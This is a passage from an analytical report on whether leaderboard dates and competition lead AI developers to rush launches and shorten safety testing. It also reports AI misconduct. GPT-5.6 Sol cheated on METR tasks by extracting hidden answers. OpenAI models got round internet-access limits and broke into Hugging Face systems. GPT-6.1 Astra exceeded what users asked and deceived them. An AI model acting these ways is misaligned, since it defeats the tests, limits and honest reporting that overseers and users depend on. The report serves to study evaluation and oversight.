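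The extra time may have been worth very little. Leading developers replace their models every few months, so they would soon have had to follow the rules for the next one anyway. The European Commission also could not fine companies under these rules until August 2026. Developers that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had already publicly committed to much of the work.

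### Quarterly results

AI developers' quarterly results have become more visible. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, 2026 reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and slower growth than in the second quarter. Investors can now compare its results from one quarter to the next, as they have long done with Alphabet and Meta, where AI models are only part of the business.

A quarter-end is a snapshot date for sales. Revenue of $17 billion a quarter is about $185 million a day. If a new model raised sales by 5%, launching it ten days earlier would add about $92 million to that quarter. An earlier launch would bring most of this gain at any time of year. The quarter-end adds only the benefit of reporting the money to investors one quarter sooner.

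That benefit could still be large when a company is raising money or its growth has slowed. But the software salespeople Larkin studied cut prices to close deals in the right quarter, and a developer can likewise offer discounts or sign annual contracts in the last week of September without changing its models. These options are easier than moving a launch, and a sales team can arrange them without asking the engineers.

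### Which dates carry the largest prizes

Nobody has measured how much these dates matter to developers, so any order is a judgement. The table starts with the date that seems to matter most.

| Date | Who reads the result | What a late developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| End of a financial quarter | Investors and lenders | Sales it could have shown one quarter sooner |
| Start of the EU's duties in August 2025 | Regulators | Two years' grace for one model |
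| TOP500 cut-off | Funders, buyers and the press | About six months on the list, if it owns a supercomputer |
| Paris summit in February 2025 | Governments and the press | Its reputation for keeping a promise |
| Month-end reading of Arena | Traders | A little publicity |
| Cut-off for the AI Safety Index | Campaigners and the press | Part of a grade |

In the earlier example, the developer began to gain from cutting ten days of testing when the prize reached $8.7 million. The quarter-end is the only date here that plausibly offers a larger prize. The month-end markets had a combined volume of $4.3 million in October, and the developer received none of it.

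The two kinds of date coincide four times a year, which makes their effects hard to separate. A group of launches in late September might be timed for investors, for Arena's ranking on September 30, or for neither. October and November don't end a calendar quarter, so an excess of launches about a week before the end of those months would be better evidence that the betting markets influence launch timing.

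## When AI models are released

If developers bring launches forward to meet a snapshot date, there should be unusually many launches just before the date and unusually few just after it. Economists call this pattern bunching. Checking for it requires a launch date for each model, and many AI models have more than one.

### Which date counts as the release

A developer can announce a model, let people use it on the developer's computers (hosted access), or publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for others to download and run. Months can pass between these steps.

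| Model | Earlier step | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Announced December 20, 2024 | Opened to outside software April 16, 2025 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | Announced February 17, 2025 | Opened to outside software April 9, 2025 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | First post September 30, 2026 | Launch post October 13, 2026 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Launched and ranked in October 2026 | No published weights at launch |

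The dates for o3 and Grok 3 come from a table of models kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The dates for Argon come from The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an article on an automated news site. Two Chinese news reports give roughly the same dates. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) describes the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

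A test of release timing can give different results depending on which step of a release it treats as the release date. Google first posted about Argon on the last day of a month and of a quarter, but its launch post came nearly two weeks later, far from the end of either. The date can also depend on the time zone. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon at 17:00 UTC on October 28, 2026, according to the timestamp on *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). It was already October 29 in Beijing, and some Chinese reports give that date.

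The best release date to use in a test of ranking dates is the first day the ranking's operator could run the model, which can come before the public has access. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Carbon at the top of the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, on the day the model was announced. Only selected users could try it then, and *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (Levytam, 2026) reports that they were cybersecurity defenders.

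The date when outsiders can use the model matters more for safety. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) counts a model as effectively available to a group only once its members have both the model and whatever they need to run it. Publishing weights is the hardest step to undo because a developer can withdraw hosted access but cannot recall copies.

Commey also shows what a developer could lose by ending a staged release early. Giving defenders early access helps only if they put protections in place before attackers get a similar model elsewhere and before the public release. In Commey's model, the chance of this works out as

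P = μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the early-access period. Commey sets λ at 0.95 a year. If defenders need 30 days on average, a 60-day early-access period gives them an 82% chance. Opening the model to everyone ten days sooner to meet a snapshot date would lower that to 77%, even if the developer announced the model on the same day.

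### How to test for bunching

Suppose that a share p0 of all days falls in some period before the snapshot dates. If developers ignore those dates, about the same share of launches should fall in the period. When k of n launches do, a simple test is

z = (k/n − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

If nothing but luck is at work, z lies above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

The number of launches just after the snapshot date provides a second check on whether developers move launches earlier to meet it. Moving a launch from the 3rd of one month to the 28th of the month before adds one launch before the date and removes one after it. If launches are unusually common before the date but not unusually rare after it, developers may favor that part of the month for other reasons.

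Three corrections are necessary:

- **Weekdays.** Developers seldom launch at weekends, and the last five days of a month can include three, four or five working days. One can compare launches with working days instead of all days, or use periods of exactly seven days, which always contain five.
- **Holidays.** Epoch AI's table has no scored model dated between December 22, 2025 and January 27, 2026. A gap like this around New Year could look like a response to a December 31 ranking.
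- **Voting time.** Any rush would come early enough to leave Arena time to collect votes. GPT-6 Astra took eight days to reach the text leaderboard. Gemini 4 Neon took four at most, while Carbon seems to have taken at least 12.

The voting time is the hardest to correct for, because someone who tries enough periods will eventually find one with an excess of launches. A researcher should choose the period before looking at the launches.

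Small samples are also a problem. The last five days of each month make up 60 of the year's 365 days, or 16.4%. Suppose that snapshot dates raised the share of launches on those days to 25%. The number of launches needed to have an 80% chance of detecting this, at the usual 5% significance level, is

n = [(1.96·√(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.84·√(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0)]²

Detecting a rise from p0 = 0.164 to p1 = 0.25 would take about 160 launches. Epoch AI's table has a little over five scored models a month, so collecting them would take about two and a half years. Quarter-ends are much harder to study because the last five days of each quarter make up only 5.5% of the year. Detecting the same proportional rise there would take about 570 launches, or nearly nine years.

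### A count of 93 models

Epoch AI's table gives scores for 93 models dated from January 1, 2025 to June 16, 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. That is enough models for a first count. The count below includes each model once, on the earliest date the table gives for any version of it. The expected numbers assume that a launch was equally likely on every working day.

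| Part of the month | Expected launches | Actual launches |
|---|---|---|
| Last five days | 15 | 13 |
| First five days | 16 | 14 |
| 8 to 14 days before the last day | 21 | 28 |
| 1 to 7 days before the last day | 21 | 21 |

Launches show no sign of a rush in the last five days of the month. If 25% of all launches really fell in those days, a count of 13 or fewer would happen only about 1% of the time. This is evidence against a strong effect of dates that a developer can meet by launching on the day, such as the end of a financial quarter, although most month-ends in the count are not quarter-ends.

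Going by Astra's eight days, the relevant period for Arena's month-end readings is 8 to 14 days before the last day of the month. There were seven more launches in this period than expected, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Developers often release several models together, so some of the launches are not independent. If each developer's launches on a given day count as one, 25 of 79 fall in this period, compared with an expected 18, and the probability drops to about 8%.

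This is weak evidence of bunching. The number of releases was not unusually low in the following week, and the excess depends on where the period begins. Moving the period one day later reduces the count from 28 models to 24, because seven models came out exactly 14 days before the end of a month.

Google accounts for much of the excess. It made eight of its 15 launches in this period, when three or four would be expected. The probability of eight or more is about 1% for a single company chosen in advance, but the table covers 11 developers, and at least one of them will often have an unusually high count by chance. Two of the eight launches came during Google's annual developer conference in May, and another was an update to a model that was already available.

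Some release dates are uncertain. Epoch AI's table lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max under both January 25 and January 28, 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 under both January 27 and February 2, 2026. Using the later dates would move Qwen2.5-Max into the last five days of January and Kimi K2.5 out of them.

The count can rule out only large effects. With 93 models, the test would reliably detect a rise from 16% to about 28% in the last five days, or from 23% to about 35% in the earlier week. Some of the models were also unlikely to lead a ranking, so their developers had little reason to care about the date. Restricting the test to models that took first place would leave far too few.

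### How briefly models lead

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and Epoch AI found that they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these models, OpenAI's o1 held the lead longest, for 98 days.

Some of the changes at the top may not be real. Epoch AI counts any model with a higher score as the new leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. In its table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Claude Fable 5, which came out almost seven weeks later, scores 161.0. Each score has an uncertainty range of more than ten points. Counting only clear differences would make some leads last longer.

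Delay matters more when leads are short. If a rival's next launch will end a developer's lead on a fixed date, launching ten days late loses about 3% of a lead as long as GPT-4's but 20% of a seven-week lead. Customers may add to the pressure to launch on time. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes businesses worrying that they will spend millions of dollars on a model that is outdated by the end of the quarter.

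None of this pressure depends on a ranking date, but short leads affect how much such a date matters. A seven-week lead always includes the end of at least one month, so a developer whose model takes the lead will top at least one monthly betting market even if it launches late. The same lead has only about a 54% chance of including the end of a quarter and about a 13% chance of including a yearly date. Developers would therefore have more reason to plan around a yearly ranking than a monthly one.

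### Launches timed against rivals

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. Google had announced the date months earlier, so OpenAI could plan around it and show its new voice assistant before Google could present its own. The timing looks deliberate, but it does not prove that OpenAI moved the launch. The main safety tests for GPT-4o took about a week.

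Better evidence of intent comes from January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model, on January 20. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 on X and said OpenAI would change its schedule in response, writing "we will pull up some releases".

It is less clear which releases OpenAI brought forward. It launched o3-mini on January 31, but Altman had said on January 17 that the model would come out in about two weeks. A bunching test can also mislead, because o3-mini is one of the 13 launches in the last five days of a month even though OpenAI had set the approximate date for its own reasons.

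Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)* reported that the model led Arena's leaderboards for text, web development and images. At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, telling them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped with the release but were not why it came that week. The model had been in development for months. But the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had turned down requests from some employees for more time to improve it. The two accounts are compatible, because competition may have stopped OpenAI from delaying the launch without causing the company to bring it forward. Refusing a delay and launching early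 would both leave less time for work on the model, but only launching early would show up as a change of date.

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic went 15 minutes early. If so, rivalry moved Anthropic's launch by 15 minutes, which could hardly have affected testing. That change does not explain why both companies had chosen the same day.

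Coincidence might explain why different developers sometimes launch models on the same day. The 79 launches in Epoch AI's table include 2,726 pairs from different developers. If developers chose working days at random, each pair would have a 1 in 380 chance of falling on the same day, so we would expect about seven same-day pairs, and there were seven. Anthropic and OpenAI shared a launch day twice, on August 5, 2025 and February 5, 2026, compared with an average of 0.4 expected by chance. Two or more shared days would occur by chance about 6% of the time, which is suggestive but not strong evidence that the two companies consider each other's launch dates when choosing their own.

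Launches were even closer together in the fall of 2026. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on Arena's text leaderboard on September 27. Google first posted about Argon three days later. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on October 12, and Google published its launch post for Argon the next day. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro the following week, and Google announced Carbon on October 28. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 followed on November 9 and Google's Neon on November 18.

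爱范儿's *刚刚，Gemini 4 Carbon 正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026) interprets Google's pace as an effort to catch up. In this account, Google had released a series of smaller Flash models while Anthropic and OpenAI kept improving their best ones, and it needed a strong product to prove itself again. This interpretation is plausible, but it comes from an outside observer, not Google. Major launches were never more than about two weeks apart, so almost any launch date would have been close to a rival's.

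### The October 2026 market

Google won Polymarket's October market on Arena's leaderboard three days after announcing Carbon. At first glance, the timing is what one would expect if a company rushed out a model to win a month-end ranking.

But the winning model was almost certainly Argon. IT之家 reported that Carbon first appeared in Arena's overall table in the week of November 9–15, with 1526 points to Argon's 1522. Even a preliminary score before that week would have put Carbon in IT之家's table earlier. 杨 says Carbon went online on October 29, but that was the date in Beijing when Google made its announcement, and it doesn't show that Carbon was on the leaderboard in time.

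Google was also the favorite well before Carbon. On October 13, 商傳媒's *AI模型競賽白熱化* (2026) reported that Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of winning the month, against 23% for Anthropic, 3.5% for Meta and less than 1% for OpenAI. By then Argon had passed Opus 5.5 on the leaderboard, with 1525 points to 1509 according to 杨. The traders were betting on companies, so a second Google model above Argon would not have changed the result.

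Carbon is unlikely to have been insurance against a rival's late launch, because a company that wanted insurance would have launched sooner. If the October market closed at noon Eastern time, as December's does, Carbon had 71 hours to collect enough votes.

Argon had plenty of time, because Google first posted about it on the last day of September, a month before the market closed. That was probably too late to collect votes for the September market. Nothing in Google's publications or the reports of either launch mentions the betting markets or the end of the month.

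On October 27, just before Carbon's launch, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of a different ranking, its Intelligence Index, with most of the weight on private questions or hidden answers. 爱范儿 reported that Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra had 57. Carbon entered the next day with 59, nine points more than Argon. The revision also moved Kimi K3.1 Pro out of the fourth place it had won a week earlier, Pearl noted, so a developer can lose a high rank without any rival launching a model.

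Google may have known that the revision was coming, since Artificial Analysis had tested Carbon before the announcement. There is no evidence that Google chose the date because of the revision. The index has no closing date, so Carbon would still have taken first place if it had launched a week later, unless a rival had released a better model first.

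## How long AI models are tested before release

Showing whether developers cut testing to meet a ranking date requires a record of when each model's testing began and ended, as well as its launch date. Developers seldom publish such a record, but external evaluators sometimes state how long they had access, and some testers have talked to journalists.

### From months to days

Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report summarized in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

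The testing period for GPT-4o was far shorter. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests into one week to meet a May launch date that its leaders had set. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

By April 2025, OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups "just days" to assess new models, according to eight people who spoke to the Financial Times (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One tester called this reckless. OpenAI said safety was still a priority and pointed to its automated tools and its tests of near-final models.

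External evaluators give similar figures. METR had one week with GPT-4.5, according to a copy of its report on Longterm Wiki. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table also includes METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra.

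| Model and release | Who tested it | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Several testers | Six months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's safety staff | One week for the main tests |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | External evaluators | One week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo and UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 15 days |
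| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | Three days |

Testing times fell sharply between 2023 and 2024, with no clear trend after that. The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because GPT-4's six months included time for OpenAI to change the model and retest it, while most of the later figures cover only the time one outside group had for testing. OpenAI's own work on a recent model can last much longer than an outside group's testing. For example, it spent "multiple weeks" attacking and hardening GPT-5.6 Sol.

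The list may also overrepresent short tests, because they are more likely to make the news. Charnock and colleagues mention that some evaluators had more time in 2025, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside groups have only rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch.

The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, as Charnock and colleagues note. METR had 15 days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 11 of them weekdays, and the other external evaluators in the table had less time. Two of the models, GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out before the code existed.

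Government institutes have worked under similar limits. In their joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the UK and US institutes warned that their testing time was limited and that more time could have broadened their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites their work as an example of unusually deep access, so they may learn more per day than other evaluators.

The most recent complaints appear in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). Some testers told Axios they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not name the models or give the number of testers, so the article supports the general pattern of shorter testing but does not add a figure.

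### Days of access and useful testing

Evaluators can spend much of their time testing a version of the model that the developer then changes. METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released on November 19, 2025.

| What happened | Date | Days before launch |
|---|---|---|
| METR received an early version | November 4 | 15 |
| METR received a second version | November 7 | 12 |
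| METR learned that the second version was final | November 11 | 8 |
| METR learned that a bug might have affected its results | November 12 | 7 |
| METR sent OpenAI a draft report | November 14 | 5 |

The warning about the bug came with advice to rerun the tests if possible. Except for some results for the early version, everything in METR's report dates from after that warning. METR therefore had seven days to act on the warning with a model it knew was final, and it used only two of them before sharing its draft.

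METR still made some use of the first eight days, studying the early version's failures to find faulty tasks and getting answers from OpenAI to its most important questions about training. But it could not complete a fair comparison of the software tools that help the model work through long tasks. It also examined the model's reasoning in only 81 runs, and hoped to do this for all its main tests in future.

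Testers can also lose days to usage limits. Axios reported that they often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. METR checked 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating. It let the model use up to 32 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. If each of the 385 runs used 5 million tokens and the developer allowed a million tokens a minute, the runs would take 32 hours with METR alone on the connection. If METR shared the limit equally with two other groups, they would take four days, too long for a three-day testing window.

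The version evaluators get also matters. In its week with GPT-4.5, METR tested an earlier version than the one OpenAI released. This problem existed before testing periods became short. The group that later became METR never had the final version of GPT-4, even though GPT-4 was tested for six months.

Refusals can keep evaluators from measuring a model's knowledge. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its tests. An evaluator that has only a few days and receives only the public version may spend that time measuring how often the model refuses.

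Even with good access, testers may not get a clear result. METR (2026) received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one without the usual safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning. It tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden answers. The estimate was 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

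METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged from OpenAI's other results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other models. A few more days with the same tasks would hardly have helped, because METR needed tasks that were harder to complete and harder to cheat on. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

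Testing is also less useful if the results come too late to affect the launch. METR's draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached OpenAI five days before release, which left little time to fix anything serious. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report on the model dated February 11 and published its review on March 12. The review led Anthropic to revise the report, but the model had been public for five weeks when the review was published.

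METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations with dates. METR published its reports on GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day each model was released. Its report on GPT-4o came out 86 days after launch, and its report on Claude 3.7 came out 39 days after. The developers may have seen results earlier, but until then customers had to decide whether to use these two models without METR's full findings.

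Evaluators also have little power to insist on a delay. METR tested the two OpenAI models under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what it published. METR did not change its conclusions because of this review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that developers give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". Chan thought this led to both short tests and limited access.

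### Late and missing system cards

Readers could answer some of these questions from a system card, but developers have released several well-known models without one. They published cards for three of the models in the table weeks after release, and never published one for a fourth.

| Model | Launch | Card | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | OpenAI announced at launch that a card would follow |
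| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | Google called the release "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | OpenAI said it was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | An xAI adviser said the company had run tests for dangerous abilities |

A late model card does not prove that the testing was late. Google told TechCrunch that it had already done safety testing on Gemini 2.5 Pro, including adversarial testing. Much of GPT-4o's card concerned new voice features that OpenAI had not yet released to most users. OpenAI said it did not publish a card for GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model, which is also fairly convincing, since the company already had more capable reasoning models.

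Google's explanation is weaker, because calling a model experimental does not make it less dangerous, and the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks before its model card appeared. Arena still ranked the model first at launch, despite the label. A developer facing a ranking date could do the same, taking the rank at once and publishing the model card later. Google advertised the first place in its launch announcement but did not give the ranking as a reason for the timing. Competition could also explain the date, because xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all released new models in February.

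When a model card is published late, it is harder to find out whether tests were cut. If a developer finishes its tests after launch and then publishes a full card, outsiders may be unable to tell which results it had when it decided to release the model. Including the date of each test in the card would solve this problem.

### Why the tests are short

The most direct testimony about why tests became shorter points to competition. The Financial Times' sources linked the shorter tests to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI, and Axios described a similar race in July 2026. OpenAI executives reportedly refused some employees' requests for more time before the release of GPT-5.2, after Gemini 3 Pro had taken the lead. A version of OpenAI's safety policy published days after the Financial Times report also allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model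 without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the overall risk does not rise much. When Obsolete, a publication about AI, asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to this policy.

Most of the testers were anonymous, however, and they described constant pressure, not a reaction to one particular launch. Their accounts show why a developer might always want to test quickly, but not how many days of testing a developer cut because of a specific rival's launch.

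GPT-4o is the best example of a fixed date limiting safety testing. OpenAI's leaders reportedly chose the launch date before the safety team had finished, so the tests had to fit the time left. However, OpenAI set the date itself, and it fell the day before Google's annual conference. Competition with Google may therefore have influenced the choice of date, which may then have limited the tests. Charnock and colleagues also mention that short evaluations help developers meet release deadlines, but they do not connect those deadlines with rankings.

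None of these sources cites a ranking date as a cause of shorter testing. The testers who spoke to journalists freely blamed competitors, so they had little reason to hide a ranking's influence if they knew of it. But they may not have known why company leaders chose a release date, so their not mentioning rankings is only moderate evidence against the idea that ranking dates shorten testing.

OpenAI probably didn't time the launch of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to lead Arena's chatbot ranking on November 30, because it first offered the model in its own coding tool. The launch date alone could suggest otherwise, since it fell 11 days before the end of the month. Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro the day before may also explain the launch date, but not when METR began testing the OpenAI model, because METR had already been testing it for two weeks by then.

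OpenAI attributes the short testing periods to automation. This must be partly true, but people still have to interpret the results. In METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of the 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff who read them decided that only 14 were. Treating those 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same kind of decision changed the estimate more than twentyfold. Automation at OpenAI also does not explain why outside groups, which use their own tests, get so few days for testing.

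Developers have good reason to test some models less when the steps between models are smaller. METR found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and treated the new model as a low-risk improvement. Charnock and colleagues likewise think evaluators need less access for a minor update than for a big jump in ability. A developer that releases 12 models a year and tests each for two weeks does 24 weeks of testing in total, about as much as GPT-4 received.

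But small steps add up. By METR's usual method, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026 was about four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier. Every two-week test could also miss a danger that takes two months to find, unless testers keep studying a model after its release and apply what they learn to the next one. The explanation also fails for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks, yet Apollo tested it for only three days, the shortest period in the table.

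Evaluators are short of staff and money. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. METR accepts free access and computing from developers but no payment for its evaluations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that one person spent three weeks on METR's first assessment inside Anthropic, in March 2026.

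This shortage explains why evaluators get less done in the time they have, but not why the time is short, since a small team needs more days than a large one for the same work. A lack of staff at the developer is a better explanation, because someone there has to set up access, answer questions and oversee security, and a company preparing a launch may have few people to spare.

Most likely, competition makes developers want to launch soon, they choose a date, and outside testers get whatever time remains. Automation and smaller steps between models probably explain part of the fall in testing time since GPT-4. A ranking date could influence the choice of launch day, but the recorded testing times can be explained without one.

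### The case for testing earlier

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, and the model may pursue goals that its developer did not intend, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. Crash tests work for cars because a car in the factory endangers almost nobody. Counting the days before launch assumes that AI models, too, become dangerous only when the public gets them.

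METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before many of their own staff use a model. It also wants them to forecast, before training a model, what it will be able to do. It still wants them to run the final tests, which it considers probably necessary but insufficient.

The argument grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got round limits on their internet access during internal tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A longer wait before launch would not have prevented it either.

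Suppose one developer lets all its staff use a new model as soon as training ends, tests it for 30 days and then releases it. A second developer tests its model several times during training and again before staff may use it, then spends five days checking the final version. The first developer tests its finished model for six times as long before launch, but the second would have a better chance of stopping harm inside the company. A shorter final testing period could therefore be harmless, or even a good sign, if the developer has moved its tests earlier.

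This does not seem to explain the short periods of outside testing in 2024 and 2025. Apollo wrote in September 2026 that, until recently, outsiders had often tested only the final version, shortly before its release. Developers may have tested earlier themselves, but they have published too few dates to show how much.

The practice began to change in 2026. During three weeks at Anthropic, METR's evaluator attacked the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This work was not tied to a launch. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that the two groups could not query the model involved and had so much material to examine that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

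Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement that OpenAI agreed to in November. Six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and study whether its models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing or internal use. Apollo had only three days with Astra, but the two periods are hard to compare because the new work covers several stages of development.

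Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo and three other groups fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. By December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the project, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The restrictions could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models would act against users, even after four months.

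UK AISI has suggested that evaluators test models again whenever the risk might have grown, instead of waiting for a launch. Its examples include when a model in training beats the previous best and when a developer connects a released model to new tools. A record of such testing would need the date of each check, the version tested and what the model could already do or access at the time.

Testing models earlier would not remove the pressure in the last few days before a ranking date, because somebody still has to test any version the developer changes in the final week.

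## Releases delayed or restricted for safety

In December 2025, OpenAI executives reportedly refused some employees more time to work on GPT-5.2. Nine months later, the company held back a new flagship model after its researchers raised safety concerns. The second case shows that competitive pressure does not always override safety concerns, but a single case cannot establish how often companies delay releases for this reason.

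### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The concerns behind the decision came from OpenAI's researchers, according to Beaumont (2026), in the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. But it was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them, and OpenAI considered its level of deception high. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether a model stays within its authority and whether it reports its actions accurately, according to Kanchwala (2026),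 in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

Outside experts welcomed the decision but wanted more than the company's own assurances. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said OpenAI had not released enough information to judge how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight of such decisions and warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed might leave the underlying problem in place. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less actually changes, and called for enforceable rules.

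OpenAI probably gave up a good chance of first place. Claude Opus 5.5 had taken the lead on Arena's text leaderboard the day before the announcement, and Google first posted about Gemini 4 Argon two days after it. When Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index on October 27, GPT-6 Astra was one point behind Opus 5.5, so a two-point improvement would have put GPT-6.1 Astra first. OpenAI also missed the October 31 reading of Arena, which settled that month's betting market in Google's favor.

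OpenAI has not said how much the decision cost in sales. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, withholding a model that would have raised sales by 5% would cost about $280 million over 30 days. OpenAI's loss may have been much smaller, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which was only 25 days old. But a company willing to lose even a tenth of that amount, about $28 million, for safety would be unlikely to release the same model for a rank prize of a few million dollars.

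OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Days earlier it had disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites, and the White House was due to host AI executives on September 29. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have been hard to defend.

The case is also weaker evidence about testing time than about release decisions, because OpenAI stopped the launch after its tests had found a problem. A developer that cuts testing short may never find the problem.

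### What OpenAI released instead

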